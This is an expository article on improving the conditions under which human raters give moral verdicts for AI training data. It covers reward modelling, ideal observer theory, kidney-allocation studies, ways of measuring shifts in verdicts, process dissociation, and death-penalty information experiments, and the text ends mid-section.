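# Giving human moral raters AI-supplied facts, arguments and time to reflect

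## What it means to improve a rater's conditions for moral judgment

Developers train AI models partly on the verdicts of people known as raters, who judge cases or a model's outputs. Some of these judgments are moral, such as whether an answer about euthanasia is acceptable or which of two patients should get a kidney. A rater may decide in a hurry, know little about the subject, or have heard only one side of it. One proposed remedy is to improve these conditions while leaving the verdict to the rater. An AI model supplies facts about consequences or arguments against the rater's first view, or the rater gets more time to think.

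### From verdict to training signal

A verdict that a developer records as training or test data is a label. The usual route from labels to a model's behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides into two steps. Raters see a question and two candidate answers, and pick the one they prefer. A separate model, the reward model, then learns to give every answer a score, r, so that the scores reproduce the raters' choices. Most developers link scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, an old method for turning paired comparisons into a ranking:

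P(raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

In the other step, the developer adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a research agenda from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain that this method is appealing because people find it easier and cheaper to evaluate an answer than to write a good one. But the reward model stands in for the raters from then on, so a mistake they share affects the scores and, through them, answers that no rater will see.

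Accuracy is hard to measure for moral judgments because they have no agreed answer key. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI help makes raters more accurate, using only datasets with labels that were at least 90% accurate and backed by experts or curated keys. With such labels, a researcher can count how many more raters get the answer right when they have help. No such key exists for whether a parent of three should receive a kidney ahead of someone who has waited longer. A majority vote is a poor substitute, since a majority can be badly informed. One person's verdict may also change over time. Standard practice asks people for their moral preferences once, according to *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), although moral judgments shift with new information and with the time and mental effort a person has to spare.

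As models become more capable, they may see considerations that their raters miss, and the raters' approval then means less. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight, commonly defined as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills (quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026). Shah and colleagues write of "amplified oversight" instead, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) explains the newer name by noting that "scalable" can also mean checking a very large number of outputs.

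The usual idea is to use AI to help people evaluate AI output. Shah and colleagues imagine a model that drafts a legal contract of several thousand pages. No lawyer could check it all in reasonable time, but a second model could point to a few suspect lines for a person to judge quickly. In a related scheme, debate, two copies of a model criticize each other's answers in front of a human judge. Much of this remains research, and *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

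Shah and colleagues also say that amplified oversight aims for feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all the AI's reasons for its output and had unlimited ability to reflect. No such person exists, but moral philosophers have debated a similar hypothetical figure for decades.

### The ideal observer, simulated or approximated

An ideal observer is an imagined judge whose reactions set the standard for moral judgment. Roderick Firth gave the best-known account in 1952. Ben-Moshe explains in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* that, for Firth, to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) lists the six features Firth required. The observer knows every non-ethical fact, can picture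 and use all of those facts at once, has no stake in the matter, has no passions that bear on it, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. Firth conceded that any plausible description of such an observer would be "a partial description of God".

A developer can use the idea of an ideal observer in two ways. One is to try to simulate the observer by building a model that predicts what a fully informed and impartial judge would say. The other is to bring real raters closer to the observer's conditions, an approach that may be called partial idealization.

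Simulating an ideal observer is the more ambitious aim, but the results are hard to check. Models can seem to imitate even ordinary human judges better than they do. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) cites a study in which models' average moral ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's, yet differed from the human averages on most scenarios and covered a much narrower range. This is possible because correlation depends on the order and relative spacing of ratings, not on their level or spread. If people rate three acts 1, 4 and 7 and a model rates them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect but two of the three ratings are wrong. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) gives an example from four models that are now old. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightly convicted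 prisoners than of wrongly convicted ones, while the models rated the two campaigns as largely equal. Newer models may well do better on such items. But researchers found these errors by comparing the models' ratings with those of real people, and they have no ideal observer's ratings to compare a simulation with.

Partial idealization avoids that problem because its output is something a person actually said. It also leaves the decision to a person, who can read the AI-supplied facts and arguments and reject them. Shah and colleagues want to keep people in amplified oversight for much the same reason, so that human values continue to determine the result.

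It is unclear whether this counts as following Firth. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, quotes Cynthia Stark's reminder that Firth never told anyone to emulate the observer; his theory is an account of what moral claims mean and offers no method for reaching them. Other critics doubt that people could emulate the observer. Linda Zagzebski finds it hard to imagine how an all-knowing being would respond, and Geoffrey Sayre-McCord thinks people could not begin to anticipate its reactions. Kawall replies that people can still get closer by learning more about a case and noticing their own biases, and that the relevant information is within human reach in a broad range of cases. That seems enough to justify trying, though it doesn't establish how close a given rater has come.

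Partial idealization gives up full information and full impartiality. A rater who has read three facts about dialysis is better informed than before but still far from omniscient, and may be partial because a cousin is on the transplant list. Giubilini and Savulescu point out that Firth made the observer omniscient because picking out the morally relevant facts in advance would already assume an answer to the question of what morality is. A real rater can't read everything, so a model or person, called the supplier, has to choose and word the help. Firth's theory has no counterpart to the supplier's choice.

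### Errors that raters themselves count as errors

The most developed proposal for applying these ideas to moral data comes from medicine. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) begins with a transplant surgeon who learned at 3 a.m. that a car crash had killed a kidney donor. The surgeon was groggy, had only a few minutes to choose the recipient, could not review the patients' charts and presumably liked some patients more than others.

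From cases like this they draw a list of things that distort moral judgment: ignorance, forgetfulness, inattention, confusion, excessive emotion and bias. They say most people already accept the list. People cite these same influences when they criticize other people's moral views, even if they forget to check their own. On this view, correcting for these influences helps raters meet their own standards rather than imposing standards from outside.

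This argument is more persuasive about what belongs on the list of errors than about how to use it. Nearly everyone agrees that bias is bad, but people can still disagree about whether a preference for patients with children is a bias. In Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's early surveys, the vast majority of participants said that race, gender, religion and wealth should not affect who gets a kidney, and almost all said that urgency and time on the waiting list should. Participants split over criminal records and the number of dependents. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accept that opponents will accuse each other of every error on the list. They propose predicting what each side would say without the errors and checking whether the two sides still disagree.

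To make such predictions, the researchers would ask the public and medical staff which features of a patient should and should not count, and tidy the answers into a list. They would then show people pairs of patients in which the listed features conflict, and have a computer learn each person's pattern of choices. The last step corrects that pattern for ignorance, confusion and bias, so the end product is a simulation. But the researchers still have to improve the conditions in which real people judge, for instance by giving some participants more information than others, to find out how large the corrections should be. They called these suggestions rough in 2021 and had not tested all of them.

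Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg claim only that the verdicts of idealized judges are evidence of what is right, and they allow that such judges might sometimes be wrong. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that an ideal observer's disapproval is what makes an act wrong, which would mean that a verdict given under perfect conditions could not be mistaken. The modest reading is safer for training data, because an assisted verdict may deserve more trust than a hasty one and still be mistaken. The surgeon, who still makes the decision, would likewise treat the system's prediction as evidence. If it matches the surgeon's choice, the surgeon can be more confident; if it doesn't, the surgeon has a reason to stop and think, or to call the ethics committee if there is time.

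Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial moral advisor resembles this scheme. They describe software that gathers facts, applies the user's own values to them and recommends an option. Its advice is conditional on the user's principles, which the user states or reveals by answering questions, whereas Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg infer a person's values from many concrete choices. A panel of experts would add basic moral filters so that the software never advises killing or stealing, and the user could decline any recommendation. Giubilini and Savulescu also hope that the software might eventually become an adviser and "perhaps even persuader". *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* summarizes the views of scholars who would rather such software prompted users to examine their own reasoning and left the conclusion to them.

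### One case, from first verdict to label

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a kidney. They give the example of two patients who are alike except that Patient A has three dependents and has waited one year, while Patient B has no dependents and has waited seven.

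Suppose a rater picks A because three other people rely on A. The researcher should record this first verdict before showing the rater any help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that people agree more often with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Showing the help at the start would also leave the researcher with no first verdict to compare with the later one.

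A model now tells the rater that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. To the rater, who had treated seven years of waiting only as a measure of who was next in line, it now looks more like most of a patient's expected life on dialysis. The interviews suggest that this fact matters to people. Keswani and colleagues gave it to everyone at the outset, so they could not compare judgments before and after people learned it, but several participants used it to set a threshold, and counted waiting time only once it fell between five and ten years.

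The rater then judges the pair again, giving the assisted verdict. It may be B, or it may remain A, because a rater can accept the fact and still think the dependents matter more. If it is B, the developer records the label "B over A", and a reward model or a model of moral preferences learns from it.

A few such changes can considerably affect the patients' scores. For another pair in the same interviews, 14 of the 20 participants chose patient A. The Bradley–Terry formula, applied to that pair alone, gives a gap between the two patients' scores of ln(14/6), or about 0.85. If help moved two of those 14 people to patient B, the gap would be ln(12/8), or about 0.41, less than half as large.

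People sometimes change their moral judgments without any help from AI. Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion during the conversation, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgments, some of whom said more information about the patients might change their decision. So a rater who changes a judgment after reading a model's input might have changed it anyway.

### Three kinds of help

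The dialysis figure is an example of a fact about consequences, supplied to correct a rater's ignorance. It can also help a rater who once knew the fact but didn't think of it. More facts are not always better, however. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suspect that people who compare patients on nine features may weigh them differently from people who compare them on three, simply because nine are confusing. Someone who keeps adding facts could therefore correct a rater's ignorance but introduce errors from confusion.

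Arguments against a rater's first verdict are meant to correct inattention and bias. A rater who chose A because of the dependents might read that this is unfair to childless people, an objection that some of Keswani and colleagues' participants raised unprompted. The argument should come from someone else because, as the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, whom Kawall quotes, explains, people are bad at detecting their own biases and others often notice them first. But arguments are a less reliable remedy for bias than facts are for ignorance, since an argument that exposes one bias can also introduce another. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's remedy for bias is mostly to hide information from the rater, such as a patient's race or religion, though a postal code can still reveal much of it.

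Time to reflect addresses the surgeon's haste and confusion, and perhaps strong emotion, if the emotion fades. It interferes less than supplying facts or arguments, since nobody has to choose any content. It also does the least about ignorance, because a surgeon given a free night but no charts would be calmer but no better informed.

When raters are given facts and arguments, the supplier chooses the content and can make it one-sided without saying anything false. The model that mentioned life expectancy on dialysis, which favours B, could just as truthfully have described what happens to children who enter foster care after a parent dies, which favours A. The likely suppliers are also not neutral. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most of the models it tested gave more weight to liberal moral concerns, and less to conservative ones, than a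 representative sample of American adults did. Raters may not be on their guard, because people can judge a model's moral advice to be as good as a professional ethicist's or better, according to research that *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews.

Where an answer key exists, researchers can check how accurate raters are when they rely on AI-supplied material. Shi and colleagues gave raters three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but it fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on those it got right. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational and do not establish that the help caused the difference. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from over-reliance, in which raters follow a model where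 they would have judged better alone.

Nobody could draw up those figures for the kidney case, because nobody can sort the model's moral views into right and wrong ones beforehand. Raters who understood something new about dialysis and raters who just went along with the model would both produce the label "B over A". So when a rater changes from A to B, we can't tell from the label how much of the change is due to the fact and how much is due to the influence of whoever chose to mention it.

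## How to measure a change in moral verdicts

Comparing a rater's assisted verdict with the first one does not isolate the effect of the help. If 60% of raters call an act wrong before they read a model's arguments and 45% do so afterwards, the 15-point drop may not be due to the arguments alone, because some of those raters would have changed their verdicts anyway. Others might have moved the opposite way if a different supplier had written the arguments.

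### Verdicts change without help

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which someone could cause one death to save five others. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", and rated it again six to eight days later. The study gave them no facts or arguments in between. On the average dilemma, 49% gave a different rating the second time, and 14% crossed the midpoint, switching from endorsing the act to opposing it or the reverse. Those who crossed it moved by 3.6 points on average. Over the six dilemmas, 54% of participants crossed it at least once.

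Choices between two options are unstable too. In the larger of two studies in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), 52 people chose between pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognize. Stability was the share of showings in which a person picked the patient they chose more often from that pair, so it could not fall below 50%. It was at least 99% for three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, but only 86% to 88% for three controversial ones. Only five people were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

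A single before-and-after comparison would show even more change than those figures suggest. If a rater has an 86% chance of picking patient B each time, independently of their other answers, their before and after answers will differ 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

*Moral Change or Noise?*, a larger follow-up with 404 people, found that on average between 6% and 20% of answers departed from a person's usual choice, depending on the pair. The share was higher when more of the patients' features favored opposite choices. Moral views may even be among the more stable ones people hold. Luttrell and Togans (2021) followed attitudes to 19 topics in five studies and found that attitudes were more stable when people saw them as moral. The size of that effect seemed to vary by topic, however, so a researcher can't apply a stability figure from kidney allocation to euthanasia.

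Haste does not seem to explain the instability. Boerstler and colleagues found that, for the controversial pairs, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For one pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, against 9.1 for the usual choice. Departures were more common when a person's other choices implied that the two patients were nearly tied. The background rate of change is therefore highest for close calls, which unfortunately are also where a developer would most want to offer help.

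Raters have reasons for some of these changes. In Keswani and colleagues' kidney interviews, two participants changed their view of whether a patient's dependents matter when asked to explain it. Another had said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't count, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life. Asking for an explanation can therefore change a verdict by itself, so researchers who ask assisted raters to explain their verdicts should ask unassisted raters too.

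Most of the changes in the week-to-week study look less thoughtful. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 participants back for a third sitting, reasoning that people who change a rating for a reason should keep the new one. Instead, people who had changed a rating between the first two sittings had about three times the odds of changing it at the third, compared with people who had not. Only about 17% of the changed ratings came from participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about the dilemmas. That figure is rough, because people may forget or misreport their reasons.

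A developer collecting training data has to decide which verdict to record. Some participants in *Moral Change or Noise?* relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, which would make their earlier verdicts better, or they may have worked out what they cared about, which would make the later ones better. Their choices alone don't show which explanation is right. The developer can at least reduce random variation by asking the same question several times and keeping the most frequent answer. For the rater who picks B 86% of the time, the majority of three independent answers would be B about 95% of the time. The sittings would need to be far enough apart that the rater isn't just remembering the last answer.

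### Changes that lean one way

In a large group, random changes tend to cancel out. If as many raters move from "wrong" to "acceptable" as from "acceptable" to "wrong", the percentage who answer "wrong" stays the same. Other influences shift verdicts mostly in one direction, and anyone comparing verdicts from before and after the help can easily mistake these influences for its effect.

One is regression to the mean. An unusual answer tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, because it was unusual partly by chance. In the week-to-week study, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. At that correlation, and with the same spread of ratings both times, people who start two points above the average should be only about 1.3 points above it a week later.

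The problem becomes serious when researchers choose which raters to help based on their first verdicts. Suppose each of 100 raters has an 80% chance of calling an act wrong on any given day. About 20 will call it acceptable at first. If a researcher gives only those 20 an argument against the act, about 16 of them will call it wrong next time, even if none of them read the argument. Studies that argue against each rater's first verdict are especially prone to this error, since chance and the argument both move raters away from that verdict.

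Raters may also give the answer they think the experimenter wants, which psychologists call experimenter demand. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names between sittings so that participants would be less likely to notice the repetition and respond to it. Hiding the repetition is hardly possible when a model has just given the rater an argument, but researchers can ask again later, when the model is no longer present. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, two weeks after participants had talked to a chatbot, to separate lasting change from compliance. A change that lasts is less likely to be compliance, though a rater might also remember the earlier answer and repeat it to seem consistent.

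Anchoring, by contrast, makes help look weaker than it is, because raters who have already stated a verdict may keep their next one close to it. Boerstler and colleagues asked participants to confirm each choice before moving on, and participants changed their choice in fewer than 2% of trials, even for the controversial pairs. Yet across all showings of those pairs, the same people departed from their usual choice 12% to 14% of the time. The confirmation step was meant to catch mistakes and did not test anchoring directly, but this difference is what we would expect if people tend to stand by an answer they have just given.

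To estimate how much anchoring matters, researchers can add a group that gets the help before giving any verdict. This group can't replace the groups that give a verdict first. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparisons between different people cannot, on their own, accurately show how far the wording of a case affects moral judgments. The same is true of the effect of help. If 58% of unassisted raters and 45% of assisted ones say "wrong", the help may have moved 13% of raters away from "wrong", or moved 30% away from it and 17% toward it.

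### Net shift

The standard remedy is a comparison group. Researchers assign raters at random to get help or not, and otherwise treat both groups alike: the same cases, the same wait and the same questions, with some irrelevant task in place of the help. The net shift, s, is the change in the assisted group minus the change in the comparison group:

s = (assisted % − first %) − (comparison group's second % − its first %)

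Regression to the mean and anchoring affect both groups. Subtracting the control group's change from the helped group's change removes regression and any drift that would have happened anyway, but it doesn't correct for anchoring's tendency to make raters resist the help. It also doesn't remove experimenter demand, because control raters, who read about something irrelevant, get no hint of which verdict the experimenters would prefer.

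*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,159 participants each judged two everyday disputes from a Reddit forum, then judged them again. Between the two rounds, some participants saw what share of forum users disagreed with them, while a comparison group only picked a topic label for each dispute. Judgments weakened, meaning that the verdict flipped or confidence fell, in 15.9% of cases in the first group and 5.3% in the comparison group. Subtracting the second rate from the first attributes about 10.6 percentage points to the display. The other third of the apparent effect would have occurred without it.

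The display also made other judgments firmer. Among people with room to become more confident, the share who did so rose from 8.6% to 25.9%. Averaging the two movements would have hidden much of the display's effect, so researchers should report movement in each direction as well as the net shift.

Unstable verdicts also make the net shift imprecise. If each group has 100 raters and a fifth of them change their verdicts, in either direction, the standard error of the net shift is about √(0.20/100 + 0.20/100) = 0.063, or about six percentage points. Chance alone could easily produce a shift of that size. With 400 raters in each group, the standard error would be about three points.

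### Two opposed suppliers

A net shift shows that the help had an effect, but not how much of the effect depended on who supplied it. To find out, researchers can use two suppliers with opposed views, A and B, and give each its own group of raters. If the net shifts are sA and sB, then:

common shift = (sA + sB) / 2

source gap = (sA − sB) / 2

The common shift is the movement that the two groups share. The source gap is how far each group's movement differs from the common shift because of its supplier. The common shift plus the source gap equals sA, and the common shift minus the source gap equals sB.

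Here are two invented cases. In both, 60% of each group first says "wrong", and in the comparison group that share falls to 58% on its own, a change of −2 points.

| | Says "wrong" after help | Change | Net shift | Common shift | Source gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, supplier A | 45% | −15 | −13 | −0.5 | −12.5 |
| Case 1, supplier B | 70% | +10 | +12 | | |
| Case 2, supplier A | 44% | −16 | −14 | −12 | −2 |
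| Case 2, supplier B | 48% | −12 | −10 | | |

Supplier A has nearly the same effect in both cases, so a study that used only A would show little difference between them. Adding supplier B reveals a large difference. In case 1, the majority verdict depends on which supplier the developer happened to hire. In case 2, the results differ between suppliers, but raters who read either supplier's material become less likely to say "wrong".

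Subtracting sB from sA cancels out the comparison group's change, so a study with no unassisted group can still measure the source gap, though not the common shift. One of the two experiments by Lyu and colleagues had this limitation because it compared opposed chatbots only with each other. If raters try to please whichever supplier they have, experimenter demand mostly affects the source gap. It seems right to count it there, since a verdict given to please a supplier depends on the supplier.

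A large common shift is more reassuring than a large source gap, but it may still come from a bias that both suppliers share. The suppliers could be two copies of one model told to take opposite sides, with the same factual gaps and the same liberal tilt that researchers have found in most models they tested. They could supply opposing arguments about euthanasia that are both framed entirely in terms of personal choice, so that raters never hear about duties to family.

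Doubt alone can also move both groups by the same amount. Suppose that reading any argument, good or bad, makes each rater change verdict with probability q. The share saying "wrong" in each group then falls from 60% to 60 − 20q percent, or to 55% if q is 0.25, although nobody has learned anything. This is a realistic worry, because the display that Chen and colleagues used contained no arguments. But this kind of doubt could bring the share below 50% only if more than half of the raters switched, so it's an unlikely explanation for the 44% and 48% in case 2.

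Researchers should also give another group both suppliers' material, in random order. Raters in groups A and B each hear only one side, so averaging the two groups doesn't show what a rater who had heard both would say. In case 1, raters who read everything might stay at 58% because the arguments cancel out, or fall to 47% because A's facts answer B's main objection. The common shift is −0.5 either way. Since the group given both has twice as much to read, a careful study would also shorten the material for some of its members, to check that length doesn't explain the difference.

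### Separating outcomes from rules

A percentage also doesn't show which moral concern has changed. If more raters accept a harmful act after getting help, they may care more about the good it does or less about the rule it breaks. Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, tried to separate the two with process dissociation, a method from memory research. They call concern with outcomes U, for utilitarian, and concern with rules against doing harm D, for deontological.

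The method needs two versions of every dilemma. In an example from *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020), a driver can avoid hitting a mother and child only by swerving. Swerving does harm in both versions. In one, the car would hit an old woman instead, which is the better outcome. In the other, it would hit a group of children, which is the worse outcome.

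Let Rc be the share of dilemmas in which a rater rejects the harm, among those where the harm does not bring the better outcome. Let Ri be the same share among those where it does. The method assumes that the rater decides by the outcome with probability U. If the rater doesn't, they follow the rule against harm with probability D. If they do neither, they accept the harm.

When the harm doesn't bring the better outcome, both concerns lead to rejection:

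Rc = U + (1 − U) × D

When it does, only the rule can lead to rejection:

Ri = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves U, and rearranging the second gives D:

U = Rc − Ri

D = Ri / (1 − U)

Suppose that raters reject 80% of the harms that don't bring the better outcome and 50% of those that do. Then U is 0.30 and D is 0.50/0.70, or 0.71. After help, the rates are 85% and 40%, so U rises to 0.45 and D barely changes, at 0.40/0.55, or 0.73. On this reading, raters came to care more about outcomes and no less about rules. If the rates instead became 70% and 40%, U would stay at 0.30 and D would drop to 0.57. The rejection rate for harms that bring the better outcome falls from 50% to 40% in both cases, so that rate alone can't distinguish them.

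These invented figures are close to real ones. *Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition* (Kunnari, Sundvall and Laakasuo, 2020) reports a survey of 1,010 people, who rejected about 76% and 43% of the harms. Those rates give a U of 0.33 and a D of 0.64 for the group as a whole. Researchers can calculate a net shift, common shift and source gap for U and D as they do for percentages.

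Some evidence suggests that U and D measure different things. Conway and Gawronski found that taxing people's attention while they judged lowered U but not D, and that encouraging empathy raised D but not U. Ludwig and colleagues note that D may reflect an emotional aversion to doing harm, a considered moral principle, or both. Conway holds, in a *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, that dilemmas can show only what processes are at work when ordinary people judge, not whether those people are utilitarians or deontologists.

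### What process dissociation takes for granted

The equations assume that raters consider outcomes first and apply the rule only if outcomes don't settle the matter. A rater might well do the reverse. The equations would then be D = Ri and U = (Rc − Ri)/(1 − Ri). With the figures from the first example, U would rise from 0.60 to 0.75, but D would fall from 0.50 to 0.40. So the finding that D barely changed depends on the assumed order, and we can't tell from the two rejection rates which order is right.

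U and D must also have the same values in both versions of a dilemma. For example, outcomes must be as likely to determine the verdict when lives are at stake as when the act would prevent only minor damage. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, in *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments*, tested a similar assumption in the CNI model, a successor to process dissociation that adds a third number for a general preference for doing nothing. They let participants skip dilemmas, which gave them enough data to estimate the numbers separately for each version, and found that the assumption failed. They did not test process dissociation itself, but earlier work had found similar failures in its uses outside morality.

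That third number is disputed. In process dissociation, rejecting the harm always means not acting, so a rater who prefers not to act gets a high D. The CNI model tries to remove this preference by adding cases in which the rule requires action. Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, object that a bias against harmful action is part of rule-based morality, so it makes little sense to subtract it. They add that a rule against killing is much stronger than a rule requiring people to stop others from killing, so the new cases don't match the old ones. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020) defended the model in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, and the dispute continued.

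Baron and Goodwin also object that participants may not accept the researchers' view of which outcome is better or which rule applies, and this objection matters more for assisted verdicts. In the survey by Kunnari and colleagues, 74% of people accepted the harm in both versions of a dilemma about abortion, perhaps because most of them saw no rule against it. AI-supplied facts can create this problem even where it didn't exist before. Suppose a dilemma describes painful animal experiments that would lead to a cure, and raters learn from a model that such experiments often fail. Raters who now reject the experiments will have a higher Ri and therefore a lower U, as if they cared less about outcomes, when they have only revised their forecast. Researchers need to ask raters, before and after the help, which outcome they expect to be better.

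The scores are also too noisy to describe individuals. Kunnari and colleagues repeatedly split nine pairs of dilemmas into two sets and scored people on each set. The estimated reliability was 0.30 for U and 0.33 for D, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Because the formula for D contains U, errors in U carry over into D. Individual errors partly cancel out in group averages, so the method may detect an effect of help on a group of raters but not on a particular rater.

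The formula fails for a rater whose U is 1 because it divides by zero. Lyu and colleagues excluded five people across their two experiments for giving only utilitarian answers. That is a small number, but if a supplier pushes raters towards judging by outcomes, the raters it moves furthest are the most likely to be excluded.

Given these problems, researchers should publish Rc and Ri alongside U and D. If Rc rises and Ri falls, raters are distinguishing more sharply between harms that bring a better outcome and harms that don't, and U rises whichever order one assumes.

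## Facts about consequences: what fifty years of death-penalty experiments show

The longest series of experiments on whether facts change a moral verdict concerns the death penalty. It goes back to *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down capital punishment as the states then applied it. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result and also argued that a punishment is unconstitutional if popular sentiment abhors it. Many Americans did not seem to abhor the death penalty, and a Gallup poll that November found 50% in favor. But Marshall gave such polls little weight because he thought the public knew so little about capital punishment. He wrote that fully informed citizens would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable".

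Researchers divide Marshall's view into three claims, known as the Marshall hypotheses: that Americans know almost nothing about the death penalty, that most would reject it if they were informed, and that the exceptions would be people who support it as retribution. These people think murderers deserve to die whether or not executions do any good. *The Effect of Biased Information on the Malleability of Death Penalty Opinion* (Kennedy-Kollar, 2008) notes that Marshall expected them to be a minority.

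Marshall replaced the verdict people gave with the one he thought they would give under better conditions. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, whose kidney-allocation proposal has the same aim, cite him as a precedent and write that a 1976 study confirmed his hypothesis. Marshall also relied on that study in his dissent in *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976), the decision that upheld new death-penalty laws. Later experiments have given his hypothesis much less support.

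### Essays, courses and the fall in support

Vidmar and Sarat (1976), in *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment*, ran the first test, with 181 randomly chosen residents of Amherst, Massachusetts. Each person answered questions about the death penalty, read one of four essays and answered again. The essays covered deterrence, problems such as racial discrimination and botched executions, both of these, or, for comparison, an unrelated topic. Support fell substantially among people who had read about the death penalty, but not enough to produce a majority against it. It barely changed among people who strongly endorsed retribution. The session took an hour, and Clarke, Lambert and Whitt (2001), in *Executing the Innocent*, point out that this left no time for reflection or discussion.

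A Canadian study by Vidmar and Dittenhoffer (1981) gave students two weeks to read, followed by group discussion, and had a much larger effect. Judging by the percentages that Kennedy-Kollar and Clarke and colleagues report, 10 of the 21 students in the informed group favored the death penalty at the start, 7 opposed it and 4 were undecided. By the end, 5 favored it and 15 opposed it. Marshall predicted this kind of reversal, but it rests on eight new opponents, some of whom may have been undecided at the start.

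The criminologist Robert Bohm doubted that a short essay could make anyone fully informed, so he used a 40-hour course, taught over four weeks at an Alabama university. In *Knowledge and death penalty opinion* (1991), Bohm, Clark and Aveni compared 190 students who took the course with 82 who took other courses. Support for the death penalty fell modestly among those who took the course, and most of them still favored it at the end. In two of the classes, the researchers also separated students by how strongly they believed in retribution. Support went from 81% to 80% among strong believers and from 23% to 7% among the rest.

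The course's effect varied from year to year. Kennedy-Kollar's review reports that support fell from 82% to 56% in the 1987 class but only from 62% to 57% in the 1988 class, with similar results in a comparison group. Bohm had asked the 1988 students to state their opinions in front of each other, and suspected that this made them reluctant to change their minds. If so, raters should give their first verdicts in private.

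There are other reasons to doubt that the information alone caused the declines. Students chose to take the course, so they may have differed from the comparison group from the start. Cox (2010), in *Assessing the Malleability of Student Death Penalty Attitudes*, notes that the instructor told several of these classes that he opposed the death penalty. Although he argued both sides in discussion, students may have wanted to agree with the person grading them.

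Two more recent studies found little or no effect. *Knowledge And Death Penalty Opinion* (Lee, Bohm and Pazzani, 2014) compared students in a semester-long death-penalty class with students in another criminal justice class. The results did not support Marshall's claim that informed people would turn against the penalty. Supporters who cared little about retribution did not change their views either, although Bohm's earlier work suggested they would be easier to persuade.

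Harmon, Falco and Taylor (2022), in *The Impact of Specific Knowledge on Death Penalty Opposition*, followed 122 students through a course whose instructor presented both sides and tried to hide her own view. The students' average score on a knowledge test rose from 49% to 64%. Their opposition to the death penalty rose from 30.3 to 32.5 on a scale from 11 to 55, an increase of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Harmon and colleagues suspect the neutral teaching is one reason the change was so small. The study had no comparison group, so some of this change may have happened without the course.

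Facts may also change how people compare punishments, even when they don't change people's verdict on one of them. Kennedy-Kollar reports that Wright, Bohm and Jamieson (1995) found no significant drop in support for the death penalty after students took a course, but the students became significantly more willing to accept life without parole as an alternative. A developer who asked only whether the death penalty is acceptable would have missed this change.

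Where support did fall, it usually recovered. Bohm and Vogel (2004), in *More Than Ten Years After*, followed up Bohm's former students and found that their support had returned to its starting level within two to three years and was slightly higher after more than ten. Harmon and colleagues mention an exception, a class of 23 whose opinions had not rebounded about a year later. Those students had led much of the discussion themselves, which may have helped the change last, but they were also followed up sooner. Whether a change has to last to count as an improvement is a separate question, but a developer who collects labels right after supplying the facts would record verdicts that many of these students later abandoned.

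### How a fact reaches a verdict

Marshall assumed that facts would not move people who support the death penalty as retribution. Clarke and colleagues think he misunderstood retributivism. Every argument for a punishment combines a moral premise with a factual one. A person who cares about deterrence reasons that the state may execute murderers if this saves lives, and that it does. A retributivist reasons that the guilty deserve to die, and that the people being executed are guilty. Evidence about murder rates bears only on the deterrence argument, but a consistent retributivist should take evidence of wrongful convictions seriously, because it bears on whether the people being executed are guilty.

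On this account, a fact can change a verdict only through a premise that the rater already holds. A simple formula expresses the idea:

change in verdict = sum, over the rater's factual beliefs, of (weight of the belief × change in the belief)

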